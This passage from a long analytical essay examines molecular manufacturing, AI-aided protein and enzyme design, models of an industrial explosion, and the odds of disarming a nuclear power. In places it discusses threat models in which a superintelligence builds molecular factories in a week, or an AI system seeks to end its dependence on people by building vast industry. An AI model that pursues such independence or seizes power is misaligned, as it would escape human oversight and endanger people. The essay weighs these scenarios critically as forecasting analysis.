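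The results also call for caution. Every author of the three papers works or has worked for CBN, which has filed patents on the technique and keeps the underlying data private. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) describes the carbon study as "pre-publication", and no outside laboratory seems to have repeated it. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, a summary of the papers, having Freitas and Merkle among the authors links the experiments to more than two decades of theory. It also means that some of the people reporting success had long predicted it.

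Cowie and colleagues identify each structure mainly by comparing its image with a simulated one, and such comparisons have misled good scientists before. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work by Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham. The group once saw bright lines between molecules exactly where it expected hydrogen bonds, but a simple model later showed that the bending of a flexible probe tip could by itself produce such lines. Cowie and colleagues also have evidence beyond these comparisons, since the tool's own images change in a consistent way after each reaction and a CBN team with many of the same members has made the two-carbon structure by a different route. They are probably right about that structure, but the four-carbon chain is less certain because nobody had reported one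 before.

### Automation and public money

AI is starting to take over some of the microscope work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes a system that finds molecules in an image, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to choose how to move them, and plans their paths. It built an artificial lattice that imitates graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) also reports on Oak Ridge's work. The 2025 system arranges molecules on a surface and doesn't bond them into a solid object, but the same approach could save a lot of tedious labour in mechanosynthesis.

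Canada's Strategic Innovation Fund helped pay for CBN's experiments, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky long-term projects, has taken an interest in "universal fabricators". Government funding could lead to more experiments, but it is weak evidence about whether a nanofactory would work.

### How much the slow progress proves

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the idea that AI would soon build molecular machines. Yudkowsky had suggested that a hostile AI might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria". The physicist found no scientific work that used that term and looked instead at attempts to build diamond by mechanosynthesis.

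The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, which aimed eventually to build a working nanofactory. It planned to assemble complex structures with many tools in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its members were theorists. Its only experimental team, Moriarty's, began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poor images of the surface. One reason was damage to the microscope's tip. On silicon, a researcher can often repair the tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and made much better progress.

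The critique also describes problems with the theory. In an early simulation by Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues, a tool with germanium atoms failed to leave its carbon pair on diamond four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. (A later paper claimed the germanium tool would always work.) Two such tools could also bond to each other and become useless. The physicist concluded nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all, and that a working one would probably not be made of diamond. AI might speed up the work, but someone would still have to prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why experiments failed.

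The account of the diamond experiments is convincing, but little evidence supports the forecast of 60 years. One team's ten months of work on diamond is almost no evidence of what a large, determined effort could do. CBN's carbon paper has 47 authors, and they had placed carbon pairs hundreds of times three years after the critique described placing a single pair as too hard. Moriarty had told the physicist that nobody had yet used a probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, but his group's 2026 review includes metal clusters built atom by atom from the tip.

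Other parts of the critique don't depend on funding. CBN worked on silicon, and nobody seems to have placed carbon on diamond in this way. Its tool molecules don't bond to one another because they are spaced apart and keep their iodine caps until the researchers need them. A factory with 10^16 arms would need a much faster way to protect and reload its tools. CBN also makes its tool molecules by ordinary chemistry, so no molecular machine has yet made any part of another.

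A reader of the critique argued that the human record is the wrong comparison, because a million superintelligences could do far more research in a few years than people have done so far. He guessed a 50 per cent chance, roughly, that they would produce something like a powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would be diamondoid. The physicist thought that even building the laboratories might take more than a year. But both thought it very likely that some material would allow self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria, though the physicist would not guess how much more impressive.

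But the choice of material matters for Bostrom's list, because Drexler's low error rates depend on stiff parts. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that without stiff parts, each step succeeds only some of the time, so the factory would need constant repair and recycling, like a living cell. It might still make remarkable things, but there would be little reason to expect it to match the speed and error rates in *Nanosystems*.

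## The route through proteins and DNA

Drexler originally planned to start with soft machines and use them to make stiff ones. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, set out the plan eleven years before *Nanosystems*:

1. Engineers learn to design proteins, the folded chains of amino acids that do most of the work in living cells, and have bacteria make them.
2. They give the proteins matching surfaces, so that the proteins stick together in water and form machines.
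3. These machines hold reactive molecules in position and build compact parts with strong bonds running in every direction.
4. The new parts make up a second generation of machines, which can work without water and at extreme temperatures, and can therefore make many more materials.

Drexler argued that cells already contain most of the parts for the protein machines. Collagen can serve as a cable, the motor that spins a bacterium's tail can turn a shaft, and a single bond between two atoms can act as a bearing. Organisms have never combined such parts into a general-purpose machine, but Drexler thought this proved little, because evolution can only produce designs it can reach in small steps. He noted that dismissing a design because it is absent from nature would also imply that wheels are useless.

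Drexler argued in 1981 that engineers could design proteins even though chemists couldn't predict how natural ones fold. Natural selection keeps any protein that folds reliably, whether or not chemists can predict its shape, but engineers can restrict themselves to proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10^1300 possible sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, engineers would have about 10^600 to choose from.

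Drexler was right about this. By 1988 chemists had designed a small protein, alpha-4, from scratch, although they still couldn't predict natural folds. Its stability was about 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. Designing useful proteins took much longer. Foresight Institute's *Protein design revolution points toward advanced nanotechnology*, written 28 years after his paper, called his proposal "decisively demonstrated", but Drexler later described the first 40 years of progress as "disappointing".

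### What the ribosome shows

The ribosome builds proteins from coded instructions. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also gives the example of algae, solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. So no law of nature rules out programmable molecular factories, or small factories that copy themselves quickly.

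But a ribosome makes only chains of amino acids, which then fold by themselves. The ribosome also needs water, fuel and prepared ingredients from the rest of the cell. Many enzymes can change one particular spot on a molecule, but each does a fixed job. To build stiff parts, Drexler's protein machines would have to be as selective as an enzyme and as programmable as a ribosome. No known organism builds solid objects with such a machine.

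Soft machines would also make more mistakes than stiff ones, and Drexler's remedy was to check the work. The final error rate is roughly

errors left = errors made × share of errors that the check misses

A machine that makes one error in 100,000 steps, with a check that misses one error in 1,000, would leave one error in 100 million steps. Cells also check for errors when they copy DNA. Drexler cited an error rate of about one in 10^11 for some cells, far lower than the ribosome's one in several thousand.

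### From predicted structures to working enzymes

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape of a protein. It learned from measured structures, and it also compares each protein's amino acid chain with related chains from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. For many natural proteins, its predictions are about as accurate as a measurement.

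Designing a new protein is the reverse problem. RFdiffusion, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, starts with random positions and removes the randomness step by step until it has a plausible protein backbone. Another program picks a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and AlphaFold or a similar program checks the result.

*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* argues that AlphaFold's success doesn't make protein folding easy in general. Evolution has left us a small and very regular set of proteins, and the essay claims that any program specialised to this set is "guaranteed to fail" outside it. The essay is right about the data, but its conclusion is too strong. Designers don't need a program that works on every sequence, for the reason Drexler gave in 1981. They have also gone beyond the known examples. *The physical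 foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a designed protein that binds exatecan, a cancer drug that had no entry in the two main databases of molecular structures.

It is much harder to design a protein that does a job, especially an enzyme, which must hold several atoms in the right places while a reaction changes them. Zhang, Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?*, collect the results of several recent attempts. The table sets them beside Anthropic's proteins, which only had to stick to a target:

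| Designed protein | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's binders | Sticks to its target | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |
| Cysteine hydrolases | Repeats its reaction many times | 18% of 190 |
| Zinc metallohydrolases | Has a measured reaction speed | 16 of 192 (8%) |
| Serine hydrolases | Shows the intended activity | 5.2%, up from 1.6% |

The 18 per cent is a big improvement, since earlier attempts at such enzymes managed 1 or 2 per cent. The zinc enzymes show how far a well-made protein can be from a working one. Of the 192 designs, 171 came out as soluble protein, but only 16 have a measured speed. (Some of the others may work a little, because nobody has confirmed that they are all inactive.)

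Zhang and colleagues also tested whether calculation could have picked out the working enzymes beforehand. They took 33 measures of the kind designers use to choose among candidates, and checked how often each ranked a working enzyme above a non-working one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. For natural enzymes and their inactive forms, the best measure scored 61 per cent, which the best of 33 useless measures might reach by chance. For the zinc designs, the best measure scored 80 per cent, but it may not do as well elsewhere, because so few of the designs worked and many of those were closely related.

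This makes computer-only records hard to interpret. RFdiffusion2 solves all 41 enzyme problems in a standard benchmark, while the original solved 16, and *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) reports a program that does even better on almost all of them. But a design passes this benchmark if its key atoms are in the right places and nothing collides with the target molecule, whether or not it would speed up a reaction.

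The enzymes in the table are also a poor match for what Drexler needs. Hydrolases use water to split molecules, whereas his machines must join them, and eventually do so without water. *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry* (2026) calls the design of enzymes for reactions unknown in nature "largely unrealized" and introduces DISCO, a program meant to help by designing an enzyme's sequence and structure together.

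### Parts that move

A machine also needs parts that move in a controlled way. In 2022 Baker's group reported protein rings fitted around protein axles, and microscope images showed the rings at several angles. The rings had no fuel, so random motion turned them in either direction. The group has since designed hinges that change shape when another molecule binds to them, and in 2024 it reported whole assemblies that rearrange themselves in a similar way.

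Progress here is slower partly because AlphaFold and similar tools mostly predict static structures. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* points out that they can't simulate how a protein changes over time or how it behaves inside a cell. A designed protein can have the right shape in a static model but lose it once its atoms start to move. The benchmark *Static Recovery Is Not Dynamic Stability* (2026) addresses this problem. Newer software such as *SwitchCraft* (2026) targets proteins that switch between shapes.

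DNA is easier to design with than protein because its pairing rules are simple. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape by sticking to it at particular places. Researchers have made some impressive devices this way:

- In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built a small assembly line. A DNA "walker" passed three stations, each of which either handed it a gold particle or didn't, so the line could make eight different products.
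- In 2018 a group in Munich made a DNA arm that electric fields can swing in milliseconds.
- In 2022 another Munich group reported a DNA motor that turns at up to 250 revolutions per minute in an alternating electric field.

The assembly line is the closest of these to Drexler's idea, but it moved ready-made particles and didn't control individual bonds, which requires far more precision. In 2016 Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz, also in Munich, built a DNA hinge that could adjust the average distance between two molecules in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. But the distance fluctuated by about half a nanometre, more than three times the error that Drexler's stiff arms could tolerate.

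### What is still missing

In March 2024 Drexler wrote in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the obstacle of protein design had "melted away" and the path was therefore "unblocked". The enzyme results suggest that the obstacle has melted away for designing shapes but not yet for designing functions. His warning that the chain of developments "remains long" is easier to defend, since several of those developments are still missing.

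Proteins aren't stiff enough for the designs in *Nanosystems*. A stiff protein fibre is still roughly 300 times softer than diamond. A protein rod with the dimensions of Drexler's arm, 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, would have a stiffness of about 0.36 newtons per metre, and its tip would be more than 0.15 nanometres off target over a third of the time. A shorter, thicker protein block, ten nanometres long and ten wide, might reach 3 newtons per metre and be that far off only about once in 3,500 tries. With some checking, that could be good enough to make simple parts, so the first protein tools would probably look more like enzymes than robot arms.

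Water is another difficulty because most proteins need it to fold and move, but the tools that CBN uses to place carbon in a vacuum would react with almost any protein or liquid around them. Drexler recognized this problem in 1981 and suggested shielding the reaction from water, as some enzymes do, and using gentler chemistry until the second generation of machines could work without water. Nobody has yet shown which gentle reactions would produce parts stiff enough for such machines.

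Living things do make hard materials. Diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, use proteins to build glass shells in seawater. The shells have regular patterns of holes, but the atoms in the glass are disordered, so the proteins control the shape without placing each atom. A protein machine that added chosen groups of atoms to a growing crystal, one after another, would be a major step towards Drexler's second generation.

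Finally, the parts must work together. Drexler pointed out that a ribosome assembles itself from more than 50 different proteins, even in a test tube. Suppose an artificial machine also needed 50 parts, and each design had an 18 per cent chance of working. With one design for each part, an engineer would have practically no chance of success. With 30 designs for each part, or 1,500 in all, the chance of having at least one working design for every part rises to about 88 per cent. That is slightly more than the 1,320 designs made and tested for Anthropic. But engineers would still have to find out which designs work, and then whether they work together. Engineers can often design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have measured every chip on it, but there is no comparable catalogue of protein machine parts.

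### A molecular factory in a week

Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superintelligence taking this whole route in about a week. In his scenario, it works out how to design proteins for particular functions, has commercial laboratories make them, and gets a person to help put them together. The result is a crude machine that works in water and takes instructions, as a ribosome does. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until it reaches molecular manufacturing. He presented this as the fastest way he could think of, and expected that a mind running a million times faster than his would find a better one.

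Yudkowsky's assumption that protein structures could be predicted has held up very well. He later recalled that in 2008 he had considered this the hardest or least likely step. AlphaFold 2 did it only 12 years later, sooner than most people expected and without anything like superintelligence. Companies will also make proteins to order, as the scenario requires, although Anthropic's tests took weeks.

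The scenario's other assumptions have much less support. One is that the first machine would work after almost no testing. A machine with 50 parts would have an even chance of working the first time only if each part had a success rate of 98.6 per cent, and the rate for today's best enzyme designs is 18 per cent. Another assumption is that each machine could build a better one within days. Six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has used a designed protein machine to build even one part of a stiffer machine.

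Yudkowsky's supporters can fairly reply that AlphaFold did not solve the problem the scenario depends on, which is finding a protein that performs a given chemical task. No superintelligence has tried to solve it, and few people have worked on Drexler's route as a whole, so the absence of a molecular factory is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. They can also cite AlphaFold as evidence that confident claims about what nobody could ever calculate have a poor record.

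Sceptics can argue that structure prediction was not the main obstacle, since solving it left most of the route's other problems unsolved, and that the later steps lack the kind of data AlphaFold learned from. A superintelligence could probably design enzymes far better than present software does, but it would first need to learn how to tell good designs from bad ones, and much of that learning would require experiments.

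How long the route takes depends mostly on how many rounds of experiments each generation of machines needs. If there were five generations, with ten rounds each and two weeks per round, the experiments would take almost two years. If each round took three days, two would fit in a week, and the experiments would take about 25 weeks.

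## From a first machine to an industry

The first molecular machine would probably weigh less than a grain of sand, whichever route leads to it. Even a complete nanofactory would change little on its own. Drexler's desktop design would make about nine tonnes of products a year, roughly one lorry-load. A state building an army, or an AI system trying to end its dependence on people, would need millions of tonnes of machinery.

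Its owner could close the gap by having the machine copy itself before it makes anything else. If the stock of machines doubles in a time T, the time it needs to reach a given size is

t = T × log₂(final amount / starting amount)

Growing from one kilogram to a million tonnes, about the weight of ten aircraft carriers, is a billionfold increase. That takes about 30 doublings, since 2^30 is roughly 1.07 billion. Someone who starts with a thousand tonnes needs only ten doublings.

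| Doubling time | From 1 kilogram to a million tonnes | From 1,000 tonnes to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 1 month | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 14 months | 5 months |
| 1 year | 30 years | 10 years |

Growth of this kind looks unimpressive until near the end. With one doubling a day, the machines would weigh only a thousand tonnes after 20 days, but a million tonnes after 30. The starting amount also matters a great deal. Ordinary industry already has billions of tonnes of machines and buildings, so it could change the world in a few doublings, even slow ones.

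### From human hands to robot factories

An industrial explosion is the rapid growth of physical production once machines can make more machines without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides it into three stages: human labour directed by AI, robot factories and nanotechnology.

At first, people would still do the physical work, but AI systems would tell them how. Workers might wear cameras and get advice while they work, and other AI systems might plan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold. They assume that workers become twice as productive, that firms become three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers doubles as people whose office jobs were taken over by AI move into manual work.

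A tenfold gain looks too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. Twice as many steelworkers also can't make twice as much steel with the same furnaces. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the foundation Coefficient Giving, uses much smaller figures in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He reports that a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50 per cent more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could fix, such as poor management. The rest comes from prices, location and measurement errors.

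Robot factories matter more because robots, unlike human workers, might double in number every year. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the first doubling time compares what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. They give $2.6 billion for production in 2022 and $5.4 billion for the physical capital, but they must mean trillions, since the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put manufacturing at $2.794 trillion that year, according to Opportimes' *Manufacturing Industry and GDP in the United States*. Dividing the capital by the annual production gives about two years either way. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI would run the factories two to four times as productively, which brings the doubling time down to a year or less.

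Their other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, because it works day and night and does the job twice as well as an average person. It would pay for itself in five months. The need to build robot factories quickly raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human labour bring it back to about one. The note's main text gives "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

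The comparison of output with capital is also flawed. Much of the output is food, medicine and clothing, which can't become part of another factory, and the calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

Growth should speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production, and Forethought assumes that halving the cost of robots would double their growth rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve every three doublings. Then the first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on. The total stays under six years, however many doublings follow.

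The doubling time has to stop shrinking before it reaches zero. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have made so far. That leaves room for 30 doublings. If costs halved every five doublings, the last ones would take a few days each, but if costs halved at every doubling, the last would take less than a second. No robot factory could work that fast, so experience curves can't hold over the whole range. Companies built up the experience behind those curves over years, which gave them time to see which products failed. If the number of machines doubles every week, there will be hundreds of times as many before anyone knows whether the first ones last two months.

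For the nanotechnology stage, the note therefore uses animals as a guide. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that machines with some kind of brain could also double in days or weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to start with rock, air and sunlight and produce wires and computers as well as more of itself.

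### What government tables imply about growth

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes mines and power stations in his analysis. He uses input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. He says that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950. Leontief's projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

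The US government publishes such tables for about 400 industries, and also records the buildings and equipment each one owns. Binder replaces every worker with robots and computers, which the industries in the table must produce too. He assumes that the owners reinvest all output, and calculates the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together. This is the largest g for which

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

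Here x lists each industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the equipment it wears out and B the equipment it must own. The equation means that all output is used to make other goods, replace worn-out equipment or add new equipment.

With a single industry, the equation becomes g = (1 − A − D) / B. Suppose that for each dollar of yearly output, the industry uses up 50 cents' worth of goods (A), must own 60 cents' worth of equipment (B) and wears out 5 cents' worth of it (D). Then g is 0.45 / 0.6, or 0.75 a year. Because growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.69 / g, or about 11 months here.

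Real economies grow far more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers. A company that doubled its factories would have trouble staffing them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could build its own workers could staff its new factories, and would not need new inventions to grow.

Binder's results depend on what he includes. All of these assume factories that run around the clock, with stops for maintenance:

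| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, with robots and computers instead of workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |
| Today's methods, without offices and other things only people need | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same, with construction delays | 0.88 | 9 months |
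| Without offices or delays, but with all power from today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |

Robots and computers take up little of this economy's output. Even if both cost ten times as much as Binder expects, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of about 18 months for factories that run 24 hours a day.

These rates apply to an economy that mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output now and would have to reach 17 per cent, so the economy would need several years of restructuring before it could grow at these rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size, and finds that output would double in about four years and again in another two. American electricity production last quadrupled between about 1960 and 1990, which took 30 years.

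Binder also considers how industry could grow faster with existing technology. A steel mill of 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, which would suit an economy where robots are cheap. Equipment could also be flimsier, because a machine built to last 30 years is a waste of material when industry doubles every year. With changes like these, his central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is a doubling time of four to eight months.

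### A power system that pays for itself in ten days

Energy is the tightest limit on this kind of growth. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If the payback time is ten days, the system produces a tenth of that energy each day, so it can't grow faster than 10 per cent a day, even if nothing else limits it.

Binder calculates a similar payback time for every industry, including the goods it needs indirectly. Today's solar power takes nearly 19 months, while machine tools take about a month, steel 19 days and computing ten days. He therefore asks how short the payback time could be for a solar power system that engineers designed for fast copying.

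His panel is a plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Its two light-absorbing layers are half a thousandth of a millimetre thick and made of perovskites, crystals that absorb sunlight very strongly. Each square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, day and night, so the film alone generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. It has to last only a year. Ordinary panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years.

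The rest of the system takes more energy to make than the film. Including converters, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the whole system takes 0.9 megajoules for each watt it delivers, and more than 60 per cent of that goes into the wiring, converters and power line. A watt is one joule per second, so the system needs 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to deliver as much energy as was used to make it.

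Factories have to make all this, and building them takes energy too. In a slowly growing economy, each factory spreads that cost over decades of output. When growth is fast, most factories are new and have produced very little so far, so the payback time rises with the growth rate:

payback time = 10.4 days + 154 days² × g

The growth rate g can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, or about 5.4 per cent a day, so the shortest doubling time is 13 days. Allowing for the time to build the factories and process the materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment per unit of output as today's do, it would be about a month, even without those delays.

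The calculation assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering progress. Nobody yet makes these perovskite cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. AI models did much of the detailed design. A twofold error in some components would not change the conclusion much, because the energy is spread across many parts.

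More importantly, the 16-day limit is for energy production, and other industries may be slower. In Binder's model of today's methods, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so the economy would still take five or six months to double. To double in weeks, it would need equally radical designs for machine tools, steel mills and everything else.

Materials would also quickly become a problem. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power. A system of this design that supplied that much would reach 100 terawatts in about six weeks at 16 days per doubling, and would then need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and engineers could probably find a design without caesium. If the system kept doubling for another three months, it would cover all the land on Earth.

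### Chips, permits and missing workers

Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about complicated products such as vehicles, robots and computer chips. Their supply chains are long, and nobody can work out from basic physics how fast they could expand. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could easily be the main bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so it could expand their production early, though he hadn't investigated this in detail.

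His reply addresses cost but not really difficulty. Input-output tables record what a chip factory paid for a lithography machine, but not how many years the manufacturer spent learning to build it. The calculation also assumes that doubling every input doubles the output, which is a safer assumption for concrete than for extremely precise machines. Robots with superhuman control might learn such work quickly, but the tables can't show that they would.

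Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. If machines could add new machines at a rate a, but each new one took a time L to start work, the growth rate would be the solution of

g = a × e^(−gL)

If each machine builds 20 copies of itself a year and every copy starts building immediately, the number of machines doubles every 13 days. If new machines take two months to start building, the doubling time rises to 38 days, and making the machines twice as productive only cuts it to 28 days. Beyond a certain point, shortening the delay speeds up growth more than making the machines more productive.

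Permits could delay construction, but Binder's faster estimates assume that they take no time. According to the earlier part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, if every building tied up its materials for two years, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17. A government could also forbid the factories. Binder answers that other countries would then build them and become much richer, so that eventually "someone would say yes". That is likely if many countries can get the technology, but less likely if a few governments control the most advanced chips.

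Some tasks may also resist automation and hold up production, as they can hold up research. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, productivity growth in the American private sector up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could do that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. His arithmetic assumes that most people can learn the remaining task, so it fails if that task is repairing a machine that only a few hundred specialists understand.

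Binder's figures also depend on AI, including robots, that can do all the work of a human. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, since the calculation doesn't address whether such AI will exist, whether its owners will reinvest most of what it produces, or whether governments will let them.

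*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, also urges caution, but on the grounds that such predictions apply economic models to conditions in which nobody has seen them work. Leontief's forecast for steel was impressive, but it covered five years of ordinary growth in an economy that still employed people. Still, anyone who expects growth to stay slow after full automation now has to say which industry would hold it back, and by how much.

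### How heat limits runaway replicators

Self-copying machines also produce heat. In 2000 Robert Freitas calculated how fast the replicators in a "grey goo" outbreak could multiply, assuming they would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new replicators. The total heat is then roughly fixed, and releasing it faster makes the Earth hotter. An outbreak slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees Celsius would take about 20 months. Faster replicators would warm it more, which would make them easier to detect.

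Heat alone would not stop the replicators, so Freitas's result is mainly an argument for monitoring for them. He also considered how fast they could spread and whether they would run out of the chemical elements they need. He thought careful monitoring would give people time to respond in all the cases he examined, but that time would help only if they had an effective response.

The same energy figure gives a rough estimate of how much power fast-growing nanofactories would need. At 100 megajoules per kilogram and one doubling a day, each kilogram of machinery uses about 800 watts. Ten thousand tonnes would therefore need 8 gigawatts, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. A million tonnes would need 800 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the world's electricity. So the first 23 doublings could run on existing power stations, but the last seven would depend on how quickly the owner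 could build new ones.

At that size, waste heat would still be a local problem. After ten more doublings, it would reach about 1.6 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, not far below the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar power would avoid much of this added heat, because most of the sunlight it uses would have heated the ground anyway.

### Whether fast change still needs molecular manufacturing

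Molecular manufacturing would speed up power production less than you might expect from how fast it could copy machines. Binder leaves molecular manufacturing out of his estimates, but he points out that a molecular industry would still have to store electricity overnight and carry it over long distances. Its batteries and wires would obey the same physics as ordinary ones, so its power supply would still take weeks to double. If the industry could do all its work where the sunlight falls, the main limit would be the energy needed to make the solar panels, and he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Algae double faster, but they don't produce electricity or build large, solid structures.

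Miniature factories may also offer a middle way between ordinary factories and molecular ones. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* noted that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller. He roughly estimated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this scaling rule, and small parts need finer tolerances, but the approach requires no new chemistry.

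Robots that can do all physical work would probably be enough to multiply industrial output several times within a decade, even without molecular manufacturing, provided that their owners reinvest and governments allow it. This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion, from economic theory, that automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

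Molecular manufacturing would still make a decisive difference to someone who starts with a single machine and no factories. At one doubling a year, a kilogram takes 30 years to become a million tonnes, and by then everyone else's industry would have grown too. Molecular manufacturing also matters for products that ordinary factories can't make, such as machines that repair cells. However, a larger ordinary industry could help develop it sooner by building thousands of laboratories to run the missing experiments. In that case the industrial explosion would come first, and molecular manufacturing would be one of its results.

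## Advanced weapons and whether a nuclear power could be disarmed

A state with fast production could build enormous numbers of weapons and still lose its cities to a much weaker enemy with nuclear missiles. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Bostrom's boldest military claim is that a superintelligence could remove this protection with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

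The protection depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit it with helping to keep the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. To escape retaliation, an attacker must destroy or disable every weapon before its owner can launch it, or shoot down any that are launched. The large nuclear powers make this hard by keeping some missiles in hardened underground silos, others on submarines, and bombers ready to take off at short notice. Russia and China also mount missiles on lorries.

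### The odds an attacker needs

If an attacker destroys each weapon with probability p, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of n weapons survives is pⁿ:

| Success against each weapon | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 400 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, the attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each weapon. A single survivor matters a great deal if it is a submarine, which can carry dozens of warheads.

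Missile defence improves the attacker's odds because a weapon must then survive the strike and get past the interceptors. If the strike destroys 99 per cent of the weapons and the interceptors stop 90 per cent of the rest, each weapon has a one in a thousand chance of getting through. The chance that none of 100 weapons gets through is again about 90 per cent, although neither system is perfect.

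The strikes may not be independent, though. Suppose all 100 rely on one satellite network, which works 99 per cent of the time, and nothing else can fail. The chance of complete success is then 99 per cent instead of 37 per cent, but a fault in the network would leave the whole arsenal intact. An attack on a shared command system would also succeed or fail as a whole.

The attacker also needs to know how likely it is to succeed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They can test missiles and sensors separately, but they can't rehearse the whole attack on another country's real forces. Fearon therefore doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses to include superintelligence, could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success. Better simulations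 would help only as far as the attacker knew the defender's equipment and plans, which the defender keeps secret.

### The candidate weapons

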